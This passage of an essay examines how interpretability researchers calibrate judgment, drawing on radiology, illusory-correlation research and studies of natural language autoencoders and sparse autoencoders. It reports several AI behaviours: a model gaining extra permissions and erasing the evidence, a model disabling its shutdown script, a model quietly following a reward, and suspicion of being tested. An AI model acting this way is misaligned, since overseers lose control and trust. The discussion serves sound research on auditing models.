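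Before training, the students were right 56% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimate that the five best students in a group would need about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes of training, to match radiologists with an average of 8.5 years' experience. They picked the five best using the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, so that lucky guesses wouldn't inflate the result. But after 1,280 images, the average student had not caught up even with first- and second-year residents.

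Showing students the same images twice worked as well as showing them new ones. Students who trained only on difficult images saw more images than students given a random selection but did worse afterwards. Chen and colleagues suspect that the difficult images misled students about what hips usually look like. If the same holds for interpretability, a researcher who studies only the strangest features of a model may develop a poor sense of the ordinary ones.

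The result shows that perceptual skill can grow quickly when feedback is immediate and reliable. But the students trained for an hour to answer one yes-or-no question about one joint, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong and work out what it means.

Feedback can also shift readers' criterion for calling a case abnormal instead of improving their discrimination. Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, gave 25 Vietnamese radiologists a set of 60 mammograms focused on a type of cancer they often missed. The radiologists reviewed their errors and then read a second set. They found 11% more of the cancers, but their specificity fell by 18.5% and a measure of overall discrimination fell by 5%, though they got better at marking where the cancers were. The second set was harder and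 contained other types of cancer, and no group read both sets without feedback, so it is hard to know how much the training caused these changes.

### When abnormal cases become rare

A reader's criterion also depends on prevalence, the proportion of cases that are abnormal. Suppose a reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If 50 of 100 images are abnormal, the reader will make 10 misses and 10 false alarms. If only 20 are abnormal, the reader will make 4 misses and 16 false alarms. A reader who gets feedback will notice that most of their errors are false alarms, and may start calling images abnormal less often. This "low prevalence effect" appears in radiology and in airport baggage screening.

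Without feedback, practice can make judgment worse. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When threatening faces became rarer, people judged neutral faces as threatening more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested both effects with blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. They analysed data from 25 novices, who first had a short training session, and 21 experts, mostly medical technologists. Everyone judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set of 360, half of the first 120 cells were blast cells, then the share dropped to 20% without warning.

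The experts were right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the novices, and their d′ was about 0.9 higher. As blast cells became rarer, both groups grew more reluctant to report them, but only if they received feedback. The experts' criterion shifted less than the novices'. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly, so the effect that Levari and colleagues found did not clearly appear.

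Feedback did not raise d′ in either group, but people did learn from it, mostly about how often to say yes. Details of the experiment may explain why this seems to contradict the results with interns and hip fractures. The blast-cell novices had already trained with feedback until they were right 80% of the time on easier cells, the images in the main experiment stayed on the screen for only two seconds, and participants got no explanations.

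Some participants did the block with feedback first, which ended with few blast cells, and then started the block without feedback, in which half of the cells were blast cells again. They remained reluctant to say yes. The novices' c was 0.89, which at their level of skill means missing roughly seven out of ten blast cells. The experts' c was 0.55, or roughly four out of ten. Neither group corrected this over the next 120 images. Experts who looked at more than 1,000 blood samples a year were not noticeably less affected by feedback than those who looked at fewer than 500.

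Interpretability researchers could carry over a criterion in the same way. Someone who practises on models with a planted behaviour will learn to expect something suspicious. If they then examine an ordinary model and get no feedback, they may keep finding suspicious things at the same rate. A researcher who has spent months on ordinary models could instead overlook suspicious behaviour when it is present.

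### What radiology offers that model internals often lack

Radiologists can learn from experience partly because someone may later find out whether they were right. In these studies, the correct answers were established by surgery, biopsies, CT scans or two years of follow-up. But Staal and colleagues note that doctors in ordinary practice rarely hear about their wrong diagnoses, and that people often interpret the absence of feedback as a sign that they were right. Researchers never find out whether many claims about a model's internals are correct.

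Human anatomy also stays the same, so what a radiologist learned about hips ten years ago still applies. A laboratory, by contrast, may replace its model within months and train a new sparse autoencoder on the replacement. Even within radiology, skill at one task carries over only partly to another. Waite and colleagues cite two studies in which radiologists' performance on screening mammograms correlated only moderately with their performance on the diagnostic mammograms that follow. A researcher's familiarity with one model's features may therefore be of little help in interpreting the next model's.

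Radiologists also see far more cases than interpretability researchers do. Chen's students read about 1,100 images in less than an hour. A researcher who studied ten attribution graphs each working day would need more than five months to see that many, and would seldom learn which of their readings were wrong. Lists of the passages that activate a feature are faster to read, so researchers could learn from them sooner if someone told them the correct readings.

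Finally, radiologists have agreed categories, such as the BI-RADS scale for mammograms or the distinction between blast cells and other cells. The three specialists who classified the blood cells for Lyu and colleagues' experiment all agreed on only 547 of 748 images, but that is enough agreement to count hits and false alarms. Interpretability researchers have no accepted rule for deciding who is right when one labels a feature "deception" and another labels it "noticing a mismatch". Until they agree on one, they can't calculate d′ or c, so they can't tell whether a colleague who finds more deception than before has become better at recognising it or just more willing to use the label.

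## When experience strengthens a mistaken belief

A researcher who reports more deception each month may also be becoming more confident in a wrong idea of what deception looks like inside a model. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuitions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions are often right. Kahneman and Klein compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed about when experience produces skill and when it produces only confidence.

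### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the expert draws the answer from that memory. This works only if the environment contains valid cues and people have a chance to learn them. Valid cues are features with a stable relationship to what is happening or what will happen next. Learning them requires long practice and quick, clear feedback.

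A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn the signs. Share prices offer no such signs, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-term political forecasting also seems to lack usable cues. In Philip Tetlock's research, experienced experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also strengthen a mistaken belief. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His best example is an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. His record would have looked excellent, and every new case gave him more reason to trust his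 hunches.

People can't tell from their own confidence whether the two conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, and confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on how good it is. Several weak clues that repeat each other can therefore make someone very sure. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each new candidate. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that someone can accept a poor overall record without doubting the next judgment.

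Real skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at a similar one. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. It encourages overconfidence because the expert's successes are real, and neither the expert nor an observer can easily see where the skill ends. An interpretability researcher could be good at predicting which words will activate a feature but poor at judging what the feature does in the model.

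### Signs that clinicians and students both saw

Psychological testing is the closest parallel to reading an interpretability tool's output. In the Rorschach test, a patient says what they see in inkblots, and in the Draw-a-Person test, the patient draws human figures. A clinician then infers hidden traits from the result. Chapman and Chapman (1982), in *Test results are what you think they are*, cite a survey in which these were the two most widely used psychological tests. Yet Schaeffer (1964), in *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test*, noted that studies of specific claims about the drawings had typically failed to support them.

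*Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes a 1967 study in which Loren and Jean Chapman investigated why clinicians kept seeing relationships that research did not find. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Most linked unusual eyes with suspiciousness (91%) and a large or emphasised head with intelligence (82%).

The Chapmans then showed students a set of drawings, each with two statements about the person who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people. They had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings was associated with any symptom. The students nevertheless reported the same relationships that the clinicians had reported.

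Loren Chapman called this an illusory correlation, where people see a relationship that is absent, weaker than they think or the reverse of what they think. He had also found it with word pairs. OpenJDM's *Illusory correlations* describes how students thought that pairs such as "lion" and "tiger" had appeared more often than pairs such as "hat" and "tiger", when all had appeared equally often. Most people also associate suspicion with eyes. The students can't have learned that association from the drawings, so the clinicians didn't need to learn it from patients either. The clinicians may have got it from test manuals, which contained the same claims.

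In 1969, the Chapmans repeated the study with Rorschach responses and homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Clinicians named signs such as seeing feminine clothing in a blot, and students reported the same signs in materials where they were unrelated to homosexuality. The study also included valid signs, which earlier research had linked to homosexuality but which had no obvious connection with it. Students tended to overlook these and report the intuitive ones, which is why the Chapmans described illusory correlation as an obstacle to using valid signs. An interpretability researcher might similarly overlook a component that matters because its label means nothing to them.

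In further experiments with the drawings, some students went through the materials once a day for three days and others took as long as they liked, but the effect was no smaller. Training may even increase it. Watts and colleagues describe an experiment by Dowling and Graham on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire with ten scales. Dowling and Graham paired the scales with statements about behaviour so that no statement went with one scale more than another. Undergraduates saw a false relationship for six of ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI saw one for nine. The course had presumably taught them what each scale was supposed to mean, so they expected more relationships. They had only taken a course, however, so the result is little evidence about clinicians with years of practice.

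### When the evidence contradicts the expectation

The claims of graphology, the practice of reading personality from handwriting, also follow the everyday meanings of words. Large writing supposedly indicates egotism, and rising lines optimism. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, cite a review of over 200 studies in which the correlation between such inferences and personality was about 0.12, too small for anyone to notice unaided.

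In King and Koehler's first experiment, 78 students who did not know graphologists' claims spent 15 minutes with a casebook of 40 handwriting samples, each paired at random with an invented personality profile. The researchers warned them that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing. The students then judged 84 combinations of a handwriting feature and a personality dimension. Another 80 students, who knew nothing about the handwriting, rated how close in meaning the words in each combination were, such as "fast" and "impulsive".

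The correlations in the casebook explained at most about 2% of the variation in the average judgments, and closeness in meaning explained roughly another 40%. The students reported seeing all six relationships that King and Koehler had taken from graphology books. Some students had received a casebook with every profile reversed. If the judgments had followed the evidence, the correlation between the two versions should have been zero or negative, but it was 0.83.

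Perhaps the students saw no pattern but felt they had to report something. To rule this out, King and Koehler gave 58 other students casebooks with four nearly perfect correlations, between 0.95 and 0.98. For each student, two of the four matched the graphologists' claims and two ran the opposite way. The table shows the average judgments on a scale from −4 to 4, where a positive number means that students reported the direction that was really in the casebook:

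| Handwriting and personality | Casebook matched the claim | Casebook reversed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and impulsiveness | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Size and egotism | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Spacing and extroversion | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Slope and optimism | 1.0 | 0.0 |

When fast writers were the cautious ones, students still reported that fast writers were impulsive, almost as strongly as when it was true. King and Koehler write that students generally got the direction right in the other reversed cases, but each row above averages two judgments, and in their figures only four of the eight reversed judgments were in the right direction. A nearly perfect reversed pattern was mostly just enough to cancel the students' expectation.

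Speed may have been the worst case because "fast" and "impulsive" are close in meaning, and because people agreed less about how fast a sample looked than about, for example, its size. People can more easily see what they expect in a vague feature, and many labels for a model's features are vaguer than "fast handwriting".

It is sensible to give weight to what you already know when evidence is scarce or noisy, but these students had 40 cases with an almost perfect pattern and were told to judge only the casebook. A more serious limitation is that they never had a prediction proved wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people learn from looking at cases, which is a large part of how researchers learn from lists of examples, but not how people learn from correction.

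### How the mistake hardens

Researchers usually form their first hypothesis about a feature from the words they associate with its label. A researcher who sees a feature labelled "deception" will look for deception in the transcripts where the feature is active, and may never consider a different explanation. The label may also lead them to read ambiguous passages as deceptive.

Memory then favours the cases that fit. To judge whether two things go together, a person needs four numbers, as in this invented example with 100 transcripts:

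| | Model deceives | Model does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 16 | 24 |
| Feature inactive | 24 | 36 |

The model deceives in 40% of the transcripts whether or not the feature is active, so the feature is useless for detecting deception. But Watts and colleagues report that people mostly use the number of cases where both occur, here the feature being active and the model deceiving, because these cases are easier to remember than events that didn't happen. The researcher remembers 16 such hits. After 1,000 transcripts with the same proportions, the researcher has 160 hits that seem to support the belief that the feature detects deception, though it is still useless for that.

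Mistaken beliefs can also support each other. A graphologist may believe that regular handwriting indicates reliability and that carefully dotted i's indicate conscientiousness. When a sample shows both, the two clues may seem to confirm the same view of the writer, but their agreement is not evidence if neither clue predicts anything.

A mistaken belief is hard to disprove when its descriptions are flexible enough to fit almost any case. King and Koehler cite a study by McKelvie in which 108 students believed more strongly in graphology after they all received the same personality description, supposedly based on their own handwriting. Such descriptions might mention that a person is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, which is true of almost everyone. Similarly, a researcher could apply the label "uncertainty" to a hesitant answer, and also to a confident one on the grounds that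 the model is hiding its doubts, so that no transcript would count against the label.

Colleagues who learned from the same examples tend to agree, and their agreement feels like confirmation. In research on graphology, different graphologists' interpretations of the same handwriting correlated at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.30 for people without training. Within both groups, people agreed far more than their accuracy could explain. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, show that whole professions can make the same mistake, using the example of bloodletting, which doctors accepted for centuries. They argue that any group needs a few people who try to disprove its conventions.

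Finally, acting on a judgment can hide the evidence against it. Managers see how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and a manager with no ability to judge applicants hires 20 of them. About 14 will do well, and the manager may take this as a sign of good judgment. But about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants, the same proportion, would have done well too. Researchers who discard every feature that lacks a sensible label have the same problem, because they never find out what those features did.

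Even trained people may fail to account for missing information. Larrick and Feiler describe research on managers who estimate demand from past sales. If a product sells out, the manager doesn't learn how many more customers wanted it. People in this situation underestimated demand even when they were trained in the basic principles and rewarded for accuracy.

### Where experience does produce accurate judgment

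The same mental processes work well in some professions. When American weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses are also almost perfectly calibrated. Larrick and Feiler attribute this to reliable cues and fast, clear feedback. A forecaster makes a prediction every day and knows by the next day whether it rained.

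Experienced people can also find cues that nobody taught them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who recognised life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they did it, but interviews about specific cases revealed a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few opposite to the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. Their agreement alone would prove little, since clinicians also agreed about the drawings, but unlike those clinicians, the nurses had blood tests that could show whether a suspicion was right.

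In a review, Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians did well on some tasks and poorly on others. Kahneman and Klein add that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error tend to know the limits of their expertise. Structural engineers, for instance, know when to consult someone who has worked with a different material.

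It is less certain whether clear feedback makes experts give up a belief they already hold. A calibrated forecaster may have learned the right cues from the start. Medical interns became more accurate after feedback on chest X-rays in the trial, which is better evidence of change, but interns have had little time to form fixed habits. Feedback also doesn't remove every illusory correlation. In experiments by Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011), participants guessed whether good and bad behaviours came from a large or a small group. They associated the more common kind of behaviour with the large group whether or not they learned the right answer after each guess. This illusion comes from differences in frequency, so it may respond to feedback differently from illusions that come from the meanings of words.

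### Signs of entrenchment

An observer can't see whether a colleague's belief is entrenched, but can look at how the colleague behaves:

| What to observe | Justified confidence | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Before a test | Names results that would count against the reading | Finds an explanation for any result afterwards |
| When someone secretly shuffles the examples | Confidence falls | Confidence stays the same |
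| Compared with a newcomer who sees only the label | More accurate | Gives much the same answers, no more accurately |
| When the same case comes up again | Usually gives the same reading | May give a different reading with equal confidence |
| Across different questions | Declines some, or is less sure | Equally sure about all of them |

The illusory correlations about drawings, inkblots and handwriting seem to have come from the meanings of words, which makes comparing an expert with a newcomer especially useful. If a newcomer who has never seen the data can predict an expert's readings from the label alone, the expert may be adding nothing to the label. The label could still be right, so this test also needs some cases with known answers.

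Experts often judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments, and the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. A model applies the clinician's rules the same way every time. But consistency doesn't ensure accuracy, since a person can repeat the same mistake.

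How well people explain their judgments can be a misleading sign of their skill. The nurses could not explain theirs at first, so an expert who struggles to give reasons isn't necessarily guessing. A fluent explanation is no more reliable, since, as Larrick and Feiler point out, an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything.

A researcher who has checked many of a tool's readings can also reasonably keep trusting it after a single failure. If they have checked only a few and an error still barely lowers their trust, they are probably counting readings they never checked as evidence that the tool works.

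## What feedback interpretability researchers get in daily work

Checking many of a tool's readings teaches a researcher little if the checks rarely expose errors. Interpretability researchers get five main kinds of feedback, roughly from weakest to strongest: output that makes sense, agreement from a colleague or a second tool, an intervention that changes the model as predicted, a correct prediction about new inputs, and the later discovery of a cause, such as faulty training data.

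Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) provide examples of all five. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors now commonly use NLAs on new models before release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had devised a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Auditors have to decide how much to believe such a text, and they approach it with habits formed in earlier cases.

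### Output that makes sense, and agreement

An NLA's text is easier to make sense of than the output of older tools. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), contrasts NLAs with sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which "don't speak for themselves". But having to interpret a graph gives researchers a chance to notice that they don't understand it.

A high training score can make an NLA's sensible text look verified, because it means the text was good enough to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such text identifies the activation but may describe it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently built a similar tool. The tool's texts were specific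 enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers classified the same activations better than the tool did. Chalnev took the 95.7% mainly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fairly good evidence that the two halves of the NLA were not using a private code. If they had been, rewording the text should have ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing it, shuffling its points or translating it into French did little harm. However, these tests would not catch a plausible mistake. If an activation means "this prompt looks artificial" and the NLA writes "the model suspects a test", the French version will identify the activation just as well.

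Agreement from a second tool is better evidence, but often only that a text has the general theme right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features mostly supported the NLA's texts, even though many specific claims in those texts were false. SAE features tend to stand for broad concepts, so they can support a text about Korean history without showing whether it names the right king.

Agreement can also measure something other than whether a reading is true. Two of the researchers graded 186 NLA texts on whether they said the model knew it was being tested, and agreed with an automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies the texts as people do, but not that the texts are correct.

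Disagreement may be more useful, because researchers can infer from it that someone is wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third paper found that both were partly correct but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Someone who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

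### Interventions that work, fail or mislead

Researchers can test a reading more directly by changing something inside the model and watching its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyme, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the NLA's text to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added enough of it, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

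The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several words, or be partly lost in the reconstruction. These explanations are reasonable, and a related intervention did work consistently on an older model at a different layer. But they also mean a failed intervention doesn't have to count against the reading. Someone who excuses failures this way while still counting successes will grow more confident whatever the success rate.

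A successful intervention can also have more than one explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked the model for an odd number in another experiment, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd answers more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

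The researchers conclude that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influenced the answer, but point out that it might represent the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain answer, rather than a belief. Steering would have the same effect in each case. The behaviour was also fragile, and did not seem to occur when the researchers used the model's public interface.

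Interventions can also make a correct interpretation look wrong. Switching off one pathway may change nothing if another can do the same job, as in the earlier example with components A and B. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also notes this problem.

What researchers learn also depends on which effect they measure. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how well attribution graphs predict the effect of switching off a feature. Many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each point in a text, and researchers usually compute the graph as if this selection stays the same. In the five pairs of public SAEs Li tested, switching off one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

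In Li's tests, the usual graph had an error of 0.739 on one pair when predicting how an intervention would change the model's features, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. A corrected graph, which selects the features again, had an error of only 0.121, but it was worse at predicting how the intervention would change the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Whether the corrected graph seems better or worse to a researcher therefore depends on which of these predictions they check. Li tested small models, so the size of these errors may not carry over to large ones.

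Researchers get the clearest feedback when they ask about a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused, because it could not both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When the team told it the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The team needed no special tools for this check, and the result could easily have contradicted their explanation.

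### Predictions about new inputs

A label for an SAE feature implies a prediction about which new texts will activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

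The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples, so the failures seem to be genuine.

Only about 6% of the interpretable features did this badly, which is fairly reassuring. But Tian and colleagues had excluded about four-fifths of their original sample, mostly because features were too rare or stopped responding when they shortened the examples. The 6% may therefore be too low for SAE features in general.

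Researchers can correct a label that is too broad by testing the feature on new texts. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" doesn't activate on half of all harmful requests, a researcher who looks only at the texts that activate it will never find out. This test can't show what the model does with the feature, so researchers still need interventions as well.

Predictions about a model's beliefs are harder to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any. The researchers could not observe suspicion directly, so they predicted when it should rise and fall. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the NLA's results in the expected direction, and making the prompts more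 realistic tended to lower the suspicion it indicated.

Šekrst and Geld object that a component that responds to artificial prompts or benchmark formats would produce the same pattern. Two of the NLA's mistakes make their objection more plausible. The NLA flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and in both the user was designing an evaluation, so it may have responded to the topic of testing rather than to a belief about being tested. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA indicated suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, and missed it even at words right next to the model's own statements of suspicion. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

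### A cause found in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian after a user mentioned vodka. The NLA's text mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the NLA's text mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

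The texts suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such data.

This is the strongest feedback in the study, because the researchers guessed the cause before they found it and the data did not come from the NLA. It strongly supports the claim that the model represented Russian early on, but gives less evidence about how. Training on such data could teach a model to represent the user as actually Russian, or only to associate this kind of prompt with answers in Russian. Retraining without the faulty data would show whether it caused the switching, but not which of the two the model had learned.

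Researchers also rarely get such confirmation, and they mostly learn from it when their interpretation is right. If they search the training data and find nothing, the interpretation could be wrong, or they could have searched for the wrong thing.

### Reading habits from claims that researchers can check

Most claims about a model's thoughts never get this kind of confirmation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on two reading habits. They look for general themes and for claims that recur at neighbouring words. They tested both habits on claims about the input text, which anyone can check.

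In this test, a language model extracted claims from the NLA's texts and judged whether each was true. Thematic claims were true more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the text concerned the Joseon dynasty, and a specific claim might be that it mentioned a particular king. In the last ten word positions of each text, claims that had already appeared at earlier positions were also more likely to be true.

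They also tried using the NLA itself to catch errors. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to reliably show whether a single claim was true.

The habits have some support, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that this evidence does not cover claims about the model's cognition. When they apply the habits to such claims, they can't see the answer and are relying on an intuition they trained on cases where they could. Whether that intuition transfers depends on why the habits work.

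Repetition helps filter out random errors. If a false claim has a 20% chance of appearing at each word, independently of the other words, it will appear at five or more of ten words only about 3% of the time. But if the NLA systematically tends to describe a certain activation as "suspects a test", and does so at 70% of the words, the false claim will appear at five or more of ten words about 95% of the time. A true claim with the same probability would appear just as often, so a reader who relies on repetition will believe the false one.

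Such errors may come from the summaries that NLAs learn from before their main training, which another language model writes. For the Claude NLAs, the researchers asked that model to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and they acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They can measure the resulting errors in claims about the input text, but the same bias could also produce a consistent and convincing story about the model's thoughts that nobody can check.

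A different weakness of trusting themes is that broad claims are true more often partly because they are less specific. "The text concerns Korean history" fits many more passages than "the text mentions King Jungjong". Similarly, "deception is relevant here" could fit a model that plans to lie, one that notices someone else's lie, or one that is merely reading about lying. An auditor needs to know which, and trusting themes doesn't help tell them apart.

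Changes to the tool may make the transfer less reliable. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA further with a reward for claims a judge could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. The share of accurate claims about the text rose considerably. Applying the reward throughout training made the NLA's output vague and full of hedges, so they used it only briefly at the end. Since the reward covers only verifiable claims, readers may notice fewer errors and come to trust the unverifiable claims more, even if those are no more accurate than before.

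A researcher who has learned how often one NLA is wrong may also misjudge the next one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), who worked with other models, describe false claims as growing under the usual training method in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, and say their alternative curbs this growth.

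### Striking patterns and formal tests

When feedback is patchy, researchers could either rely on trained judgment or insist on formal tests. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic defend judgment. They argue that people in a mature science know which hypotheses to compare and what their measurements mean. Interpretability researchers are still finding out which hypotheses to consider, and they seldom get a new one from a single number. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a 19th-century physicist trying to explain the sun's energy, who could not have thought of nuclear physics.

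Numbers can also be wrong in ways that researchers discover only by looking at the features themselves. Olah and Jermyn's team once tried a change to how it trained SAEs, and the summary statistics were promising. When researchers later looked at the features, they realised that the statistics were misleading.

Olah and Jermyn decide whether an observation is real by looking for what they call the "signal of structure". This is a pattern that is too complex to be noise and could only have come from the object under study, not from the measurement or any other source. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he did not need statistics to know that they were there, and they would have been just as real if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first.

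Structure in a tool's output is hard to interpret because it may not come from the network being studied. Olah and Jermyn make an exception for saliency maps, whose shapes may come from the photograph, and the results on random networks suggest that the structure in SAE features can likewise come from the text. Structure is even weaker evidence in an NLA's output, because a language model writes it and would produce fluent, detailed sentences about almost anything.

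Researchers can find a real pattern without knowing what it means. Smith and colleagues found far more structure in SAEs than chance would produce, but when they typed in an ordinary sentence, the active features often had no clear explanation. Olah and Jermyn warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Lan and colleagues want claims that outsiders can audit. They recommend testing an explanation on a broad range of data, comparing it with random baselines, intervening on the model, and reporting the cases that don't fit. They also cite Méloux and colleagues' proposal to treat interpretability as statistical inference, which means stating how uncertain an explanation is and testing it against explicit alternatives. They propose a public platform where people can attach replications, criticisms and failed experiments to a claim at any time, and trace the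 evidence and assumptions behind it.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Olah and Jermyn want quantitative work where the measure is trustworthy, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They mainly disagree about whether researchers already know enough to standardise their tests. Judgment seems better suited to noticing a phenomenon, and formal tests to deciding between two explanations of it. The platform would also help researchers learn from experience by showing them which of their own past claims had failed. But this feedback could take months to arrive and would cover only the claims they had published.

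Researchers also disagree about how early to test. Google DeepMind's team recommends tying a project to a task with a measurable result, and aims to find out within two weeks whether an approach is working. For free exploration, it suggests setting a time limit and then talking to someone outside the project. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, considers measurable tasks useful for checking a finding at the end but not very helpful during the research. The DeepMind team considers his group unusually successful at exploring, but doesn't expect most researchers to manage without the limits.

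### How researchers revised their trust in SAEs

The history of SAEs shows which kinds of feedback changed researchers' minds. The early successes were real but hard to generalise from. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that several were detailed studies of a single example, that the quality of their comparisons varied, and that researchers had published few negative results. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild an activation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says these scores improved but that it was unclear what the improvement meant.

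A failed prediction changed the team's view. The team had expected a classifier using a few SAE features to ignore irrelevant details and so cope better with unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests contradicted this. A classifier with about 20 features did well on data similar to its training data, but clearly worse on new kinds of requests, including new tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A linear classifier handled both almost perfectly. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

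Smith and colleagues did not treat this as decisive on its own. Other groups had found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported such results after testing SAEs on 113 classification tasks. It also found that simple methods did about as well as SAEs at spotting misleading patterns in data, one of the uses that had looked promising. That September, the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, thought the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead".

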